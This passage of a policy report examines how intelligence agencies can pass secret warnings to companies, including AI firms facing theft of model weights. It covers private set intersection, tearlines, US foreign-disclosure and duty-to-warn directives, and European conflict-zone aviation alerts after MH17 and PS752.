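The obvious solution is hashing. A hash function turns any input into a string of characters that looks random, and nobody can run it backwards. The agency could hash each address on its list and send the hashes to a company, which would hash the addresses in its own records and look for matches. If the company couldn't reverse the hashes, it would learn nothing about the rest of the list.

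Unfortunately, the company can hash every address and build what *Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009) calls a "reverse dictionary", which gives the address for each hash. An address in IPv4, the older and still very common system, has 32 binary digits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses. According to *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020), a million graphics cards of a model from 2019 can compute about 5,700 trillion hashes per second, or 5.7 billion each. At that rate, a single card could hash every IPv4 address in less than a second.

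Adding a long secret number to each address before hashing would stop outsiders from doing this, because they would have to guess the number too. It would not stop the company, which needs the same number to hash its own records and could use it to build the dictionary.

Private set intersection avoids this problem by letting two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the other items. In the version that *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) uses, one side learns which items match, and the other learns only how many items the first side submitted.

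One way to do this relies on being able to apply two powers in either order. If you cube a number and then raise the result to the fifth power, you get the same answer as if you took the fifth power first. This is still true if you keep only the remainder after dividing by some fixed number. Suppose the agency has three secret addresses, P, Q and R, and the company has five addresses in its log, the first of which is R. A public rule turns each address into a starting number, and both sides agree to keep only remainders after dividing by 23. The agency secretly chooses the power 3 and the company secretly chooses 5.

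1. The agency cubes its starting numbers and sends the remainders to the company, in random order.
2. The company raises those remainders to the fifth power.
3. The company raises its own starting numbers to the fifth power and sends the remainders to the agency.
4. The agency cubes them and returns them in the same order.
5. The company compares the two sets of results.

| Address | Starting number | After its owner's power | After both powers |
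|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator P | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Indicator Q | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Indicator R | 4 | 18 | **3** |
| Log entry 1 (the same address as R) | 4 | 12 | **3** |
| Log entry 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Log entry 3 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Log entry 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Log entry 5 | 13 | 4 | 18 |

The number 3 appears in both sets, so the company knows that its first log entry is on the agency's list. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trial and error. Real systems use numbers too large for this to be practical, so the company learns nothing about P and Q except that the agency has two other indicators. The agency learns that the company submitted five entries but not what they were.

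The company also can't build a reverse dictionary by itself, because the agency has to apply its secret power to each guess. The company could still add guesses to its list. If it submitted all 4.3 billion addresses, the agency would notice and refuse, but the agency might not notice a few hundred guesses among a million genuine entries.

The more basic limitation is that the company knows its own records, so when it learns that entry 1 matches, it also learns that this address is on the secret list. The company has to learn this to act on the match, but it may be exactly what the agency was trying to hide. If only three members of the hacking group knew about that server, keeping P and Q secret does little to help.

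The agency could instead let the company learn only the number of matches. The company would then know that something was wrong but not where to look. But if it could repeat the comparison with different lists, it could find the matching entry by submitting half its records, then half of whichever half matched, and so on. A million entries would take about 20 rounds. To prevent this, the agency would have to limit the number of comparisons, which would make it harder for an honest company to check new records each day.

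It may be better to reverse the roles so that the agency, not the company, learns of the match. In the second invented case, a foreign weapons programme uses a front business to open accounts with AI companies. The agency knows the payment details of several such businesses but not which AI companies they use. It could compare its list with each company's customer records and warn only the company with a match. The other companies would learn nothing, and the agency would see no other customers. It would still have to choose between emergency release and a tearline for the warning.

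Companies might be reluctant to help a spy agency search their customer records, even if the mathematics hides nearly everything. They would also have to trust that the agency's list contained only genuine threats, not, say, journalists or political opponents. An independent inspector with a clearance could check the list beforehand.

Researchers have worked on these methods for years. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) covers how many organisations can find items that at least a certain number of them share. Several AI companies might use this to spot a shared attacker without government help. No intelligence agency is publicly known to use private set intersection to warn companies. The method also wouldn't help with the stolen login, because the agency already knows which company the login belongs to.

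### Choosing a method

An official can use more than one of these methods for the same threat. On the first night, the official might give one engineer the account name under the emergency rule. By the next evening, the official could use an unclassified tearline to tell the rest of the company why its passwords had changed. The address of the hackers' rented server could go into whatever machines already protect other companies.

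| Method | Speed | Detail | Risk to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency release | Minutes or hours, if an authorised official agrees that the rule applies | Potentially everything an engineer needs, but only for one or two people | Moderate or high, because uncleared people learn a secret and the hackers may notice a precise response |
| Tearline | Up to 24 hours if urgent, generally up to seven days if routine | The danger and some advice, often without the account name or address | Low if the writer removes enough |
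| Secret indicators in machines | Possibly minutes once the system is running, but months to set up | Exact details for the machines, and little or nothing for staff until there is a match | Low before a match, but higher afterwards if the company learns the indicator or the hackers notice that something blocked them |

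## When can a warning based on intelligence cross a border?

American officials can send a classified warning to another country if doing so benefits the United States and the government there will protect the information. If the warning draws on other countries' intelligence, those countries normally have to agree. Officials can move faster when they expect the danger within 24 hours, but even then the warning goes to the foreign government, which has to pass it on to the company.

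### Why a clearance stops at the border

No government has to accept a security clearance that another government has granted. Governments that regularly share secrets deal with this by signing security agreements to protect each other's classified information. American intelligence agencies normally put each foreign relationship in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*, and the United States and Britain have a separate agreement on protecting the information they exchange. Under such agreements, one government can usually confirm to the other that a visitor holds a clearance, but the host still decides what, if anything, to show the visitor.

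Suppose the Californian company in the invented case keeps its weights in a data centre in Norway. The head of security, who has an American clearance, goes to a government room in San Francisco and hears about the stolen login. If officials allow it, the head of security can go back to the office and disable the account remotely. Nobody in Norway has to hear anything secret, so the location of the servers hardly matters.

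The border matters much more if the hackers may already control the remote access system, because somebody in Norway then has to search the servers or pull out a cable. The engineer on duty there is Norwegian and holds a Norwegian clearance from an earlier job. Although the head of security also has a clearance and works for the same company, he or she can't explain the danger to the engineer. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (Directive 403) allows only government officials to decide to disclose American intelligence to foreign recipients.

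Officials could send the warning to the Norwegian government and let it brief the engineer. They might also be able to tell the engineer directly. Directive 403 defines "foreign entities" as foreign governments, international organisations of states, and anyone else the Director of National Intelligence adds. Foreign citizens and contractors with no connection to a state normally fall outside the definition. An official could therefore treat the engineer like any other person without an American clearance and use the domestic emergency rule, which does not mention citizenship. But few officials would want to give a Norwegian classified information without telling the Norwegian government, which is also better placed to check who the engineer is.

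A newer directive, ODNI's *Strengthen, Expand, and Diversify Intelligence Community Engagements*, encourages this kind of direct contact. ODNI issued it in January 2025, four days before President Trump returned to office, and it covers both American and foreign private companies. It instructs agencies to make more use of tearlines and one-time read-ins, and to help protect intellectual property critical to American national security. Any classified sharing must still follow existing secrecy rules, so the directive gives officials no new power to warn a foreign engineer.

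### The ordinary test

The harder case is a Norwegian AI company with no American office and no cleared American employee. An American agency might learn that a hacking group has a login for the servers that store the company's model weights. Directive 403 and its companion, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (Guidance 403.1), set the conditions for telling Norway.

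The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates both to March 2013. ODNI still lists them, along with the emergency guidance and the duty to warn described below, but it is reviewing all its policies, so the details may change.

The disclosure must fit American foreign policy and bring the United States an identifiable benefit. Rescuing a Norwegian company may not be enough by itself, but officials can also count support for an alliance or the prospect of getting similar information in return as benefits. Keeping a powerful model away from hostile hackers would also protect Americans. This condition should be easy to meet for a friendly country.

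Officials must also be confident that Norway is able and willing to protect the information about as well as the United States would. Norway needs the originating agency's approval to use it for any purpose other than the agreed one. For example, if the Norwegian police wanted to use the report to arrest a member of the group, they would have to ask first.

Norway also may not pass the information to "any other party" without that approval, including the threatened company. If the Americans forget to give it, an official in Oslo may know about the stolen login but not be allowed to tell the people who could disable it. The Americans should therefore state exactly what Norway may tell the company, such as the account name and the deadline for disabling it.

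In exceptional cases, Directive 403 allows officials to share intelligence with a government whose safeguards are weak, if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak. This exception could help a country with a large data centre and little experience of keeping secrets, though an agency would probably send it a much vaguer warning.

Some intelligence is harder to release:

- The agency may have intercepted the group's messages under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs much of the spying that relies on American internet companies. It can then share the messages abroad only if the act or the court that oversees this surveillance permits it. Emergencies do not remove this restriction.
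- Privacy rules limit what agencies may tell foreigners about "US persons", a term that includes American companies. If the report mentions that the group also attacked an American cloud provider, officials may have to take out the provider's name.
- A report that reveals intelligence about the receiving country generally needs the approval of the Director of National Intelligence. This would matter if the group had an accomplice in a Norwegian ministry, because the warning would also show Norway what American spies knew about its own officials.

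How quickly a warning can cross a border depends largely on who produced the report. An agency can release its own intelligence as soon as its disclosure officer agrees. It can often do the same with another agency's report if nothing on it restricts foreign release. If the report is restricted, the agency has to ask the originator, which should generally answer a routine request within seven working days. As with a tearline, the originator must explain a refusal, and the Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies can't.

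### One veto for each contributing state

Between states, originator control is called the third-party rule. A government that receives another's intelligence must get permission before passing it to a third government. Under Guidance 403.1, American agencies may not release intelligence that came from another government, or from joint work with one, without that government's consent.

Suppose the warning for Norway draws on three countries' work. The Americans intercepted the message with the login, a British agent identified the person who sent it, and the Dutch found the server that the group plans to use. The United States can decide for itself whether to share the intercept, but it needs permission from Britain and the Netherlands to share the rest. The British may worry about their agent, and the Dutch may be watching the server for an unrelated reason and not want the group to abandon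 it.

Each extra ally that contributes intelligence to a warning makes quick agreement to share it less likely. If each ally independently had a 70% chance of agreeing within a day, two allies would both agree in time in 49% of cases, and five would all agree in 17%. The 70% is invented, and close allies may be more likely to agree than that. But a warning based on many countries' secrets could easily be better informed than a purely American one and still arrive too late.

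The official can often avoid the problem by leaving out what the ally supplied. Norway needs the account name urgently but can manage without the sender's identity, so the warning can omit the identity, which came from the British. This fails when an ally supplied the essential detail. If the Dutch had discovered the account name, the Americans would do better to ask them to warn Norway directly, since a state doesn't need permission to share its own secrets.

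The third-party rule is frustrating in an emergency, but it encourages countries to share intelligence. The Dutch would tell the United States less if they expected everything they shared to reach a dozen other governments. An American official who ignored the rule to protect one company might leave other companies without Dutch warnings for years.

### When the danger is less than a day away

ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* (Guidance 403.3, April 2014) allows the head of an intelligence agency, or someone the head designates, to share intelligence with foreign recipients who would not normally be eligible for it. As under the domestic emergency rule, the sharing must respond to an imminent threat to life or be in defence of the homeland, but the ordinary procedure must also be too slow.

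An emergency may include something officials expect within the next 24 hours that could endanger American or allied lives, or could "damage or destroy" critical infrastructure in the United States or a friendly country. It may also include something that could ruin a joint operation vital to American interests. Planning for operations not expected within 24 hours does not count as an emergency.

Stealing a model's weights does not fit these examples neatly, because the thieves copy the weights and the servers keep working. As under the domestic rule, an official would have to argue that an imminent theft counts even if the harm comes later. The case would be much clearer if the intruders planned to sabotage a model that hospitals were using.

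As under the domestic rule, an authorised official may disclose only the absolute minimum. The official should remove clues to sources and methods as far as practical and use a tearline if one exists. They should also try to consult the originating agency, ODNI, the CIA and the State Department beforehand, though some emergencies may leave no time.

The warning must travel through government channels. An American official using this guidance can't phone the Norwegian company's night engineer directly and has to find a duty officer in Oslo who can make the call. The official must also seek a promise from the recipient not to disclose the intelligence further, in a signed agreement if practicable. As with an ordinary release, the Americans need to specify what Norway may tell the company.

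After the disclosure, the official must report to the originating agency within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and in any case within 30 days. The domestic rule requires much the same report but allows 72 hours instead of 24. The intelligence remains classified under both rules.

It is less clear whether an official may pass on an ally's secret in an emergency without asking the ally. The guidance applies regardless of any restrictive markings on the report, but it does not mention the ban on releasing other governments' intelligence without their consent. An American lawyer might conclude that the emergency power overrides the ban. The Dutch might still regard the disclosure as a broken promise, so the official should at least try to call them first.

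### A theft in 12 hours and a theft in five days

At 9 p.m. on a Monday in Washington, which is 3 a.m. on Tuesday in Oslo, the agency learns that the group will start copying the Norwegian company's weights in 12 hours. That is well within the 24-hour limit, and a seven-day procedure would be too slow. If the agency's designated official accepts that the theft threatens lives or the homeland, the emergency guidance applies.

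By midnight in Washington, 6 a.m. in Norway, the official might then have sent Oslo the account name, the servers it opens and the expected time of the theft. That would leave nine hours before the copying was due to start. A Norwegian official would still have to find the right person at the company, who might be asleep and would have good reason to doubt a stranger's story. But the biggest risk of delay is probably in Washington, where lawyers could spend the night debating whether the theft of a model is an emergency.

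Suppose the agency learns on the same Monday evening that the group will start on Saturday evening. The emergency guidance does not apply, so officials must use Directive 403 and Guidance 403.1. If the agency produced the report and no other country contributed, its disclosure officer could approve the warning that night. If another agency has to approve it and takes the full seven working days, the answer will arrive on Wednesday of the following week, four days after the theft. The requesting agency can ask for a faster answer, but the directive sets no deadline for one. The 24-hour procedure for urgent tearlines may not help, because it requires a threat to Americans or the United States.

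| | Theft in 12 hours | Theft in five days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Guidance 403.3, if the theft counts as an emergency | Directive 403 and Guidance 403.1 |
| Reason for sharing | Threat to life or defence of the homeland | Benefit to the United States |
| Who approves | Agency head or someone the head designates | A disclosure officer, usually at the originating agency |
| Other American agencies | Consulted if there is time | Must approve if their report is restricted |
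| Other countries that contributed | Unclear whether they must consent | Must consent |
| Time needed | Hours | Hours to more than a week |

The five-day case may become an emergency on Friday evening, when the theft is 24 hours away. An agency that has had no answer all week could then release the same warning under the faster rule. By that time the company's offices would be closed for the weekend, and its engineers would have lost four days they could have spent looking for other ways in. An official should therefore request an ordinary release on Monday night and prepare an emergency version in case no answer comes by Friday.

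The 24-hour limit stops agencies from calling every future danger an emergency. But the guidance already restricts the faster rule to cases where the ordinary procedure would be too slow, and that condition alone would exclude most cases that can wait. ODNI could drop the fixed limit for specific, credible threats and let officials use the faster rule whenever an answer through the ordinary procedure would probably arrive after the event.

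### How Britain decides

Britain publishes less about these decisions. One public rule is in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs the interception of messages. Before British authorities hand intercepted material to another country, the person who issued the warrant, usually a minister, must consider whether limits on copying, disclosure and storage will apply there. That person decides how far these limits must apply, if at all.

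A British minister therefore seems to have more freedom than an American disclosure officer, who must normally expect the recipient to protect the information nearly as well as the United States does. This could make Britain quicker to warn a country with weak safeguards. It also makes British decisions harder to predict, since no British equivalent of the American 24-hour rule appears to be public. An AI company in Norway that wanted to know how fast Britain could warn it would have to ask the Norwegian government, which might know from experience.

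### The duty to warn

The disclosure rules allow officials to warn foreigners but seldom require it. An exception is Directive 191, which James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, issued in July 2015. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015), an American intelligence agency that obtains "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans and extends to threats against places of business.

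Agencies can waive the duty to warn if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations. They can also waive it if the victim already knows of the threat, is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024) reports that the waivers extend to foreign partners' sources, so an agency may also withhold a warning to protect an ally's secrets.

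Sometimes an agency can protect the source by hiding who is giving the warning. In 1995 a CIA team in northern Iraq learned that Iranian Revolutionary Guards planned to kill an American missionary living there. The officers warned the missionary but said they were from the State Department. The directive also allows agencies to deliver warnings anonymously, but an anonymous warning about a stolen login would work badly because companies receive many anonymous messages about their passwords and ignore most of them.

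An agency that learned of a plan to bomb an AI company's data centre while people were working inside would have a duty to warn the company, even a foreign one, but not if the plan were only to steal the weights from an unattended building. The blog emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* argued that serious hacks should also trigger the duty, partly because the NSA had secretly treated threats to property as threats of bodily harm. But the directive defines serious bodily injury as an injury that risks death or causes permanent disfigurement or impairment, and its reference to places of business most naturally means the people in them.

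In the second invented case, a foreign weapons programme uses an AI company to learn how to grow a virus. If the agency had specific information about a planned attack with the virus, it would have to warn the intended victims or their protectors, perhaps the government of the target country. Another gap is that nobody would have to warn the AI company, because it is neither a victim nor a protector, although suspending the programme's accounts might be the easiest way to prevent the attack.

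Outsiders have little power to enforce the duty to warn. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists sued for records showing whether American agencies had tried to warn him. The CIA, the FBI, the NSA and ODNI refused to confirm or deny that they had any such records, according to the Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*.

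Congress has since given Directive 191 some support in law. The U.S. Code's *Requirements with respect to duty to warn former senior officials* (2025), enacted that December, responds mainly to Iranian plots against former American officials. An agency that warns an American inside the United States must immediately tell the FBI, which keeps a record. The statute also preserves existing duties under the directive, but it adds nothing for foreigners or for companies that face only theft.

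### Warnings to Iran and Russia

The United States has applied its duty to warn even to rivals. In January 2024, two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The Independent's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* reported that American officials had privately warned Iran that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was preparing an attack, although the two countries have no diplomatic relations. Iran received the warning more than a week before the bombing, according to Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (2024) noted that Iran denied there had been a warning.

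Two months later, on March 7, the United States warned the Russian security services about a threat to large gatherings and concerts in Moscow, according to the US Mission to the OSCE's *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024). (The OSCE is a European security organisation to which both countries belong.) The warning named Crocus City Hall as a potential target, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*. President Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as "provocative statements". On March 22, gunmen killed 144 people at the hall.

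Bad relations therefore do not prevent a warning. The United States had given Russia many other warnings since September 2023, during the war in Ukraine. But the Congressional Research Service calls sharing intelligence with adversaries an exception to the norm, and both 2024 warnings concerned planned killings, so neither is good evidence that Washington would tell Moscow or Tehran about a stolen AI model.

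The Russian case also shows how hard it is to apply a 24-hour limit. The American embassy told its citizens to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours, but the attack came 15 days after the warning, as DW pointed out. The Americans were right about the place but wrong about the timing. An agency that knows which login the hackers hold could easily be just as wrong about the night they will use it, so it should not have to prove that the theft is hours away.

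Rivals may also ignore a warning or turn it against the sender. The Kremlin treated the American warning as "proof" that the United States was involved in the attack, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024). In 2011 Russian officials warned the United States about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his younger brother two years later. An American review concluded that U.S. officials had not followed up adequately.

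These failures are better known than the successes, because an attack that police prevent gets less attention. We therefore can't tell from the public record how often rivals act on warnings. One reported success became public in December 2017, when Putin thanked President Trump for a CIA tip that the Kremlin said had stopped a bombing in St Petersburg.

Even allied governments can struggle to judge a warning that comes without its source. *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Israel repeatedly told the United States over the past year that Iran planned to assassinate President Trump, and that American intelligence officials could not independently verify this. A warning about a stolen login is easier to check. The company can find out in minutes whether the account exists and what it can open, and disabling the account does little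 harm even if the warning is wrong. A foreign government that distrusts Washington may therefore be more willing to pass on an account name than a general claim that somebody is planning a theft.

### Should the duty cover cyberattacks?

Cortney Weinbaum, who led a study at the research organisation RAND, has proposed extending the duty to warn to cyberattacks, theft of intellectual property and disinformation. Weinbaum argues in *The Intelligence Community Doesn't Warn About All Attacks Against the US Homeland*, published in Defense One, that foreign states increasingly attack businesses and ordinary people, who often receive no intelligence about the threat. The Director of National Intelligence could make the change by amending Directive 191. Analysts would then nominate warnings for release to particular organisations or to the public. Weinbaum expects this to need no extra resources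 in the first year, after which agencies could decide whether they needed dedicated staff.

The proposal would help most by reducing officials' incentive to stay silent, because they would have to justify silence as well as disclosure. Directive 191 protects foreigners, so if its new terms did the same, an American agency would have to consider warning the Norwegian company, rather than merely being allowed to.

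The main objection is that the duty would cover too many cases. Credible, specific plots to kill someone are fairly rare, but hackers try to steal from companies every day. Agencies could spend much of their time preparing warnings about minor thefts, and companies that received too many might stop reading them. For this reason, the claim that the change would need no new resources seems optimistic, at least if agencies took the duty seriously.

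Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to warnings about hacking than to warnings about murder. Agencies often learn about hackers by breaking into their systems, sometimes through software flaws that the agencies want to keep using. A warning could lead the hackers to those flaws. Officials would probably invoke the waiver for sources and methods in many cases, and few people would expect them to risk a valuable source to spare a company a financial loss.

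Extending the duty to warn to foreign companies is also difficult because the United States spies on some of them. The current duty does not cover threats from the American government, and an extended one would need the same exception. Even with that exception, warning a foreign company about every other hacker might help it find the American ones.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could keep the existing waivers and cover only credible, specific intelligence that somebody is about to steal one of the most capable AI models. There are few such models, so the extra work would be modest, and a theft could harm many people besides the company's owners. Officials would still have to decide which foreign companies to include. Few would object to warning a Norwegian company. If criminals were about to steal a model from a Chinese company, the theft might be just as dangerous to Americans,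 but an official who proposed warning Beijing would have to persuade colleagues to help a competitor.

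## How do other international bodies use intelligence that states hold?

In Europe, governments share secret intelligence about conflict zones with each other, and an EU agency uses the results to advise airlines where not to fly. Airlines learn that an airspace is dangerous, but not how the governments know. The system handles long wars fairly well, but in January 2020 it took eight days to publish advice about Iran after an Iranian missile hit an airliner. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also accepts intelligence from states, mainly to decide what its inspectors should check, so it can spend months on a single tip.

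### What airlines did not know about eastern Ukraine

On July 17, 2014, a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The plane was flying at 33,000 feet, and Ukraine had closed the airspace to civil aircraft only below 32,000 feet. The missile came from a Buk system, which can reach 80,000 feet.

Some of the warning signs were public. On July 14 and 16, Ukraine lost two military aircraft that it said were flying above 6,000 metres (about 20,000 feet). Ukrainian officials blamed more powerful weapons than those used earlier in the conflict. According to *MH17 Crash*, the Dutch Safety Board's summary of the official investigation, the suspected weapons could also reach airliners at cruising altitude. The Independent reported that Ukrainian officials had briefed Western diplomats about the first loss. But as far as the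 Board could establish, no state warned its airlines that the airspace above the fighting was unsafe. On the day of the attack, 160 civil aircraft crossed the area before Ukraine closed the airspace.

The Independent's account suggests that Western intelligence services knew more about the weapons in the area than the aviation industry did. The lost aircraft were in the news, though, so secrecy was probably not the main problem. The governments gathering intelligence on Ukraine were interested in the military and political situation, and the Board found that none of them had considered what it meant for airliners overhead.

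The Dutch government took a similar view of its own role. In January 2015 its foreign minister, Bert Koenders, said there had been no reason to pass its information on to airlines, and that doing so would "absolutely not" have prevented the attack (DutchNews.nl, 2015). CTIVD (2015), the committee that reviews the Dutch intelligence services, investigated what the services had known and whether they had a legal duty to keep foreign flight paths safe. The Board's summary says the services had no information suggesting an actual threat to civil aircraft. It also says that whether they had such information is the wrong test, because airlines and governments should consider dangers even when they are unsure of an armed group's weapons or intentions.

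It was also unclear who should have warned Malaysia Airlines. The flight left from Amsterdam and 193 of the dead were Dutch, but the Netherlands was not responsible for advising a Malaysian company on its route. The airline relied on information available to the whole industry and, as international rules allowed, made no separate assessment of the conflict.

### From a secret to a bulletin

A European task force proposed a remedy, and the EU Conflict Zone Alerting System began work in early 2016. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues the advice, a task that EU law gave it in 2018. EASA's *Information on Conflict Zones* sets out the current procedure, and the Dutch Safety Board's *Safe flight routes* (2021) describes how governments handle the secret part. An assessment normally goes through five steps:

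1. Airlines and their associations tell officials what they have noticed and what they want to know. They hear nothing classified in return.
2. The EU's intelligence centre, which has no spies of its own, compiles classified summaries for the participants.
3. Representatives of the member states meet in a risk assessment group chaired by the European Commission. They share confidential information about threats and try to agree on a risk level. At the time of the Board's review, they rated four situations separately: aircraft on the ground, taking off or landing, at medium altitude and at high altitude.
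4. EASA drafts advice, consults the member states and obtains the Commission's agreement.
5. EASA publishes the advice or sends it to national authorities.

The group meets every three months, and more often in urgent cases. Any state can bring information, but none has to, and some states know far more than others about a given war.

Suppose a French agent inside a militia reports that the militia has acquired long-range missiles. The French representative can tell the group about the missiles without mentioning the agent. The group rates the risk at high altitude as high, and EASA advises airlines to avoid the country's airspace. The militia learns only that European officials consider that airspace dangerous, which newspapers may have been reporting for weeks.

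The published advice is much like a tearline that many governments have approved. The French agent has extra protection because any of the other states could have supplied the information. France also keeps some control, since it chooses what to tell the group and can object to the draft.

EASA's advice takes three forms.

| Form | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict Zone Information Bulletin | Anyone | The danger, and usually advice such as avoiding a country's airspace |
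| Information Note | National authorities, and the airlines that need to know | More detailed operational information and recommendations |
| Alert on EASA's online platform | Member states, EU institutions and airlines that have joined | Regular news of incidents, risk areas and developments in conflicts |

None of the three is binding, and EASA can't ban a flight. The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada can forbid their own airlines to enter foreign airspace, while France can only advise. When the Board reported in 2021, the Dutch government chose not even to advise the airlines, and left the decision to them.

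Classified details can still reach an airline through its own government. Since 2016, Dutch intelligence officers have met representatives of KLM and other airlines in a confidential expert group. The group met nine times in the year to June 2018. The officers describe the situation, including which weapons are present and what they can do, and answer the airlines' questions. Airlines told the Board that they used this information to check what they heard from local staff and commercial services.

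These contacts don't extend across national borders. KLM and Air France belong to the same company, but neither may give the other classified information from its own state. Dutch operators of business jets and helicopters never signed the agreement that created the expert group, so they don't receive its information.

### When states have not agreed on a risk

EASA can act before the states agree on a risk level. The Dutch Safety Board's *Flying over conflict zones* (2019) describes the options EASA had at the time. If there was no common assessment, it could publish a bulletin directing airlines to warnings that individual states had issued. If a threat emerged suddenly, it could ask for an emergency meeting of the risk assessment group. If a meeting was impossible, it could draft a bulletin, get the Commission's approval, and send the draft to national aviation authorities for endorsement.

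EASA sent its most urgent news in rapid alerts to a network of national contacts, who passed them on to airlines. It did this in April 2018, when it expected air strikes on Syria launched from over the Mediterranean.

EASA can still issue bulletins and notes without a common assessment, though an urgent one needs at least the Commission's approval. Skipping the meeting saves days, but EASA may then have to write the advice without hearing what the states' intelligence services know.

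### The 2019 review

In 2019 the Dutch Safety Board found that airlines were better informed than before MH17. Of the 36 airlines it surveyed, 25 said they received more information about conflict zones, and 20 said the information had become more accurate or useful. Twenty-nine had access to information from their national intelligence services. These are the airlines' own opinions, and those that answered may have been unusually interested in the subject.

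The Board also found that the new arrangements suited long conflicts better than sudden ones, because news of an abrupt change still travelled mostly through informal contacts. An airline without the right contacts might hear of the change too late. Some airlines also complained that the information was not detailed enough for a proper risk assessment.

### Flight PS752

A sudden crisis came less than a year later, when an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad on January 2, 2020. Six days later, an Iranian missile hit Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Board's 2021 report reconstructs what airlines and governments did during that week and afterwards.

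| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 3, 23:09 | The US aviation authority warns of Iranian retaliation and an accidental danger to airliners |
| January 6, 12:08 | Dutch military intelligence sends the expert group several scenarios for the region |
| January 7, 22:30 | Iran starts firing ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq |
| January 7, 23:45 | The United States bars its airlines from Iraqi airspace |
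| January 8, 00:10 | The United States bars its airlines from Iranian airspace |
| January 8, 01:15 | KLM stops flying over both countries |
| January 8, 02:48 | PS752 crashes |
| January 8, later | EASA sends states a note advising airlines to avoid Iraq |
| January 10 | The risk assessment group meets, and EASA adds Iran below 25,000 feet |
| January 11 | Iran admits shooting down the plane, and EASA advises avoiding all Iranian airspace |
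| January 16 | EASA publishes a bulletin on Iran |

The United States issued its first ban 75 minutes after the first missile launches. The European system could not have acted that quickly, because representatives had to travel to Brussels to discuss classified information, and the Commission had to announce a meeting several days in advance so that they could plan the trip. After the meeting, EASA needed agreement on the text. It also had no authority to send its notes directly to airlines, so a slow ministry could cause further delay.

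EASA's public bulletin was late and weaker than its private advice. On January 11 EASA had privately advised airlines to avoid Iran at every altitude, but five days later the bulletin rated the risk as high only below 25,000 feet. The Board did not investigate why EASA considered higher altitudes safe. It did report that states can find it difficult to agree because they have different economic and diplomatic interests and judge the same danger differently.

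Airlines and governments had been warned of the danger that killed the passengers of PS752, and flights continued, so the loss can't be blamed mainly on slow European paperwork. The first American warning, on January 3, mentioned surface-to-air missiles and the risk of an accidental attack, and EASA forwarded it to its member states. Between January 2 and 7, no state told its airlines to avoid all of Iran, even though some could have done so on their own authority. KLM considered whether a missile might accidentally hit an airliner at cruising altitude and judged it unlikely.

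The Board therefore asked for a change in how people judge these risks. It argued that nobody can estimate the chance of a mistaken attack in an unpredictable conflict well enough to rely on a low figure. If such an attack is conceivable and the course of the conflict is uncertain, airlines should stay away until the situation is clearer. This would sometimes ground flights unnecessarily, and an airline that diverts alone loses money to competitors that don't, but a few days of detours do far less harm than the loss of 176 lives.

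The Board also made two recommendations about the European system, listed on its *Safe flight routes* web page. It asked the Commission to publish bulletins faster and to include advice that fits airlines' operational needs. It asked EASA to add more information and analysis to the online platform without making it slower. The platform, which EASA had launched that February, is quicker because it mostly carries unclassified information. During the pandemic, encrypting and decrypting secrets for remote meetings took so long that officials sometimes circulated less detailed versions instead.

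A faster public bulletin matters most for airlines outside the EU. Ukraine International Airlines was not in the Dutch expert group, and EASA addressed its private notes to European authorities. Anyone could read a public bulletin, but no new one was available on the night of January 7.

### The same region in 2026

EASA acted much earlier the next time. *Iran and neighbouring airspace* (2026), an EASA bulletin dated January 16, told airlines to stay out of Iranian airspace at all altitudes. Possible American military action had put Iran's air defences on alert, and EASA considered them more likely to mistake an airliner for a military aircraft. The United States and Israel attacked Iran six weeks later, on February 28. The warning was close to the precaution the Board had recommended, since it came before the fighting started.

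On the day of the attack, EASA issued another bulletin, *Airspace of the Middle East and Persian Gulf* (2026), which advised airlines to avoid Iran and ten other countries. Same-day publication is a large improvement on eight days, but the comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the agency had been watching a slow build-up and the strikes were public knowledge. A surprise attack that only one intelligence service expected would be a harder test of the system.

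EASA may also have acted faster by relying less on states' secrets. It based the February 28 bulletin on information available to itself and the Commission, while its January bulletin and its July version of the Middle East advice also drew on information from member states. A revision on March 18 followed an assessment by the risk assessment group, according to Airways (2026). The February 28 version was valid for only two days unless EASA extended it. A short validity period makes it easier to publish on incomplete evidence, because an unnecessary warning soon lapses.

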